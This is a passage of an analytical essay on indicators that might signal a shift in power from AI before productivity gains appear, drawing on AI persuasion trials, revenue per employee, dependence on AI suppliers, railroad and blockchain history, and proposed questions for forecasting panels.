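Luther's publications had sold more than 300,000 copies before the German princes began seizing monasteries, so success in changing minds can come before a shift in power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers.

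AI seems to persuade people better than human debaters do by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims.

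Five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was too small to detect. If a campaign's AI had talked to a tenth of all voters, a 1.9-point effect would have moved average opinion by only 0.19 points. The participants had also volunteered for a paid study and typically chatted for 14 minutes, and few voters would volunteer to talk to a campaign for that long.

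Even if the effect lasted, it would be unclear who gained from it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could go to the richest campaigns or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue. It could also go to small charities that can't afford canvassers.

### Results per worker and per official

Listed companies publish their revenue and staff numbers every year, which makes revenue per employee easy to track and fairly hard to fake. But it would not have picked up the earlier generation of AI in American firms, where investment raised sales and employment together. It can also rise for other reasons. Nvidia's revenue per employee rose from about $2.1 million to $3.6 million in the year to January 2025, mainly because demand for its chips soared.

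METR (2026) tried to get closer to measuring output by asking 349 technical workers how much more value AI helped them create. It distinguishes value from speed because AI also changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard that wouldn't have been worth the days needed to build it by hand. The answers are still self-reported, and METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong such estimates can be.

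The number of staff each manager oversees is harder to interpret, because easier supervision could push it either way. If AI lets one person supervise more work, companies should need fewer managers. But when railroads made supervision easier, the American government put more managers in its local offices. In May 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 10.5 million managers among 152 million employees, or roughly 13 or 14 other workers for each manager. That ratio is a useful baseline, though it doesn't count the AI agents that some people now supervise.

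Results per official are the best of these measures because they directly reflect state capacity. The payment cards in Andhra Pradesh cut missing money by about 41% within two years, long before any effect could have shown in India's GDP. Tax agencies publish many of the necessary figures. In October 2024, the US Treasury reported preventing or recovering more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments over the previous year, up from about $650 million. It credited machine learning with $1 billion of that.

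However, the Treasury was reporting on its own success, and an agency can improve its results by pursuing easier cases. It can also gain control over the wrong people, as happened with the fingerprint checks in Jharkhand. The most trustworthy figures come from trials that introduce a system in some offices before others.

### Dependence on one supplier

Many governments now rely on American AI, much as Germany, after losing its cables, depended on lines that Britain could tap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States and about 10% in China. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, foreign users lost access too. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now limit Europe's access to the newest models more than European regulation does.

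Many countries publish databases of the companies their governments pay, though these leave out secret military contracts. A large contract alone is weak evidence that a government depends on a company, since the Pentagon's Maven project continued after Google withdrew. Dependence is better measured by how long a government would take to replace a supplier, and interruptions like the one in June give the best evidence of that. The company can also be the dependent one, since a company that earns most of its money from one government has little leverage over it.

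### Counting several signs together

If three signs each double the odds and are independent, together they multiply the odds by eight. A forecaster who starts at 25% would then reach odds of 8 to 3, or 73%. If the three signs always appear together, the second and third add nothing, so the odds only double and the chance rises to 40%.

Real signs fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half the time all three share one cause, so that they appear or fail to appear together, and half the time they are independent. The chance of seeing all three is then:

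If power shifts first: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60³ = 0.408

If it doesn't: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30³ = 0.164

The ratio is only about 2.5, much nearer to two than to eight. Even if the signs share a cause a tenth of the time, three of them together multiply the odds by 4.7. A small overlap lowers the ratio this much because three independent false alarms coincide only 2.7% of the time (0.30³), while one shared cause can produce all three at once.

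Persuasion, research efficiency and the gap between internal and released models all depend on how good the newest models are, so one breakthrough could move all three. Forecasters would learn more by combining one of them with a different kind of measure, such as tax collected per official or the time needed to replace a supplier.

### A test on railroads and blockchain

Two of the indicators, the largest owner's share and dependence on one supplier, can be checked against the history of American railroads. The network grew from about 9,000 miles to about 30,000 in the 1850s. In 1860 the Illinois Central, then the longest railroad in the world at about 700 miles, had little more than 2% of that track, so its national share would not have worried a forecaster. But it crossed long stretches of prairie that had no other railroad, and forecasters could have used published maps to count the towns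 with only one line. That count would have warned them at least a decade before the companies' power over shippers became plain.

Blockchain, which lets many computers keep a shared record without a central authority, disappointed promoters who expected in the 2010s that it would take power from banks, registries and governments. In June 2014 an organization called GHash.IO briefly directed more than half of the computing power that secures Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain. That share in principle let it block other people's payments, and it counted as a warning sign under the ownership test.

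Other people owned most of the machines in the Bitcoin mining pool GHash.IO, though, and could easily move them elsewhere. Many did, and GHash.IO promised to stay below 40% of the network's computing power. Businesses could also keep their existing databases. In November 2022, the shipping company Maersk and IBM announced that they would close their blockchain for shipping documents because too few companies had joined. In the same month, Australia's stock exchange dropped its plan to settle trades on a blockchain and wrote off about A$250 million. Bitcoin became valuable, but few institutions came to depend on it.

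Forecasters tracking ownership shares would therefore have missed the railroads' power and overestimated blockchain's, while those tracking dependence would have judged both correctly. But two cases chosen with hindsight are weak evidence, and ownership shares would have worked well for Western Union and the holding companies. Dependence can also produce false alarms. Most towns have only one water supplier, but it rarely gains much power because the town owns or regulates it.

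### Capability and market share are not power

A sceptic could object that almost all these figures measure organizations' capabilities or market share. The leading AI model could change every few months, for example, without anyone having to obey its developer. On this view, forecasters who track them will mistake ordinary commercial success for a shift in power.

The objection is correct about any single figure. Only dependence and results per official come close to measuring whether people comply. But direct evidence of power tends to arrive late. The court ruling against Google, for example, came some 16 years after the company became powerful. Capability and market share are useful because they can reveal an advantage before an organization uses it, as American Airlines eventually did with its booking system.

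Forecasters can reduce false alarms by looking for two signs before raising their estimate of a power shift much. The first is that a company leads in ability or computing power, and the second is that customers can't switch and rivals can't catch up within months. The lead should count for little without the second sign. This rule would still miss an organization that gained influence secretly, since neither sign would be public.

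### What forecasting panels ask

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest regular survey of expert opinion on AI. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), explains that the institute asks computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public each month for numerical forecasts of what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events.

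Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey questions come close to the indicators here. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round on AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the building of data centres. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round on AI's effect on society by 2040, the arrival of artificial general intelligence and the length of tasks AI can complete. Another survey asked economists, AI professionals and superforecasters about GDP, productivity, employment and inequality.

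Short summaries of such surveys can mislead. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objects that the institute's blog post made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did.

The topics these surveys list concern ability, money and work. None of them is who will be able to make others comply. Panels could fill the gap with questions like these, each to be settled by the end of 2028 unless another date appears:

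| Indicator | Question | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Will OpenAI and Anthropic together use more than half of the world's AI computing power? | Patel's forecast implies yes; Epoch AI's illustration implies narrowly no |
| Research efficiency | Will a released model be ten times as efficient as the best human attempts on TasteVal by the end of 2027? | Likely if the three-month doubling continues, unlikely at the old rate |
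| Internal models | Will a leading developer use a model for six months before any outsider can? | At the recent rate, efficiency would quadruple in that time |
| Persuasion | Will a randomized trial in a national election find that AI conversations moved at least 1% of the people contacted to change their vote? | Enough to matter in a close race if a campaign reached most voters |
| Revenue per employee | Will the top tenth of firms in insurance or law gain 10% on the typical firm within three years? | More than four times the average gain that American executives expect |
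| Staff per manager | Will American employers have 20 other workers per manager by 2030? | About 3 million fewer managers in a workforce of the same size |
| Results per official | Will a trial find that AI raises the tax collected per official by 20%? | About half the proportional effect of the Indian payment cards on theft |
| Dependence | Will a government outside the United States lose a model its officials use, for a month or longer, because of an American decision? | Longer than the 19-day interruption of June 2026 |

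Panels could also replace the invented 60% and 30% with estimates from people who know the field. They would ask forecasters how likely it is that a large shift in power will come before a productivity gain if, say, OpenAI and Anthropic come to use more than half of the world's AI computing power, and how likely it is if they don't. Forecasters who accepted the illustrative figures would answer 40% and 16%. If forecasters gave nearly the same answer to both questions, the indicator would not be worth tracking for this purpose.
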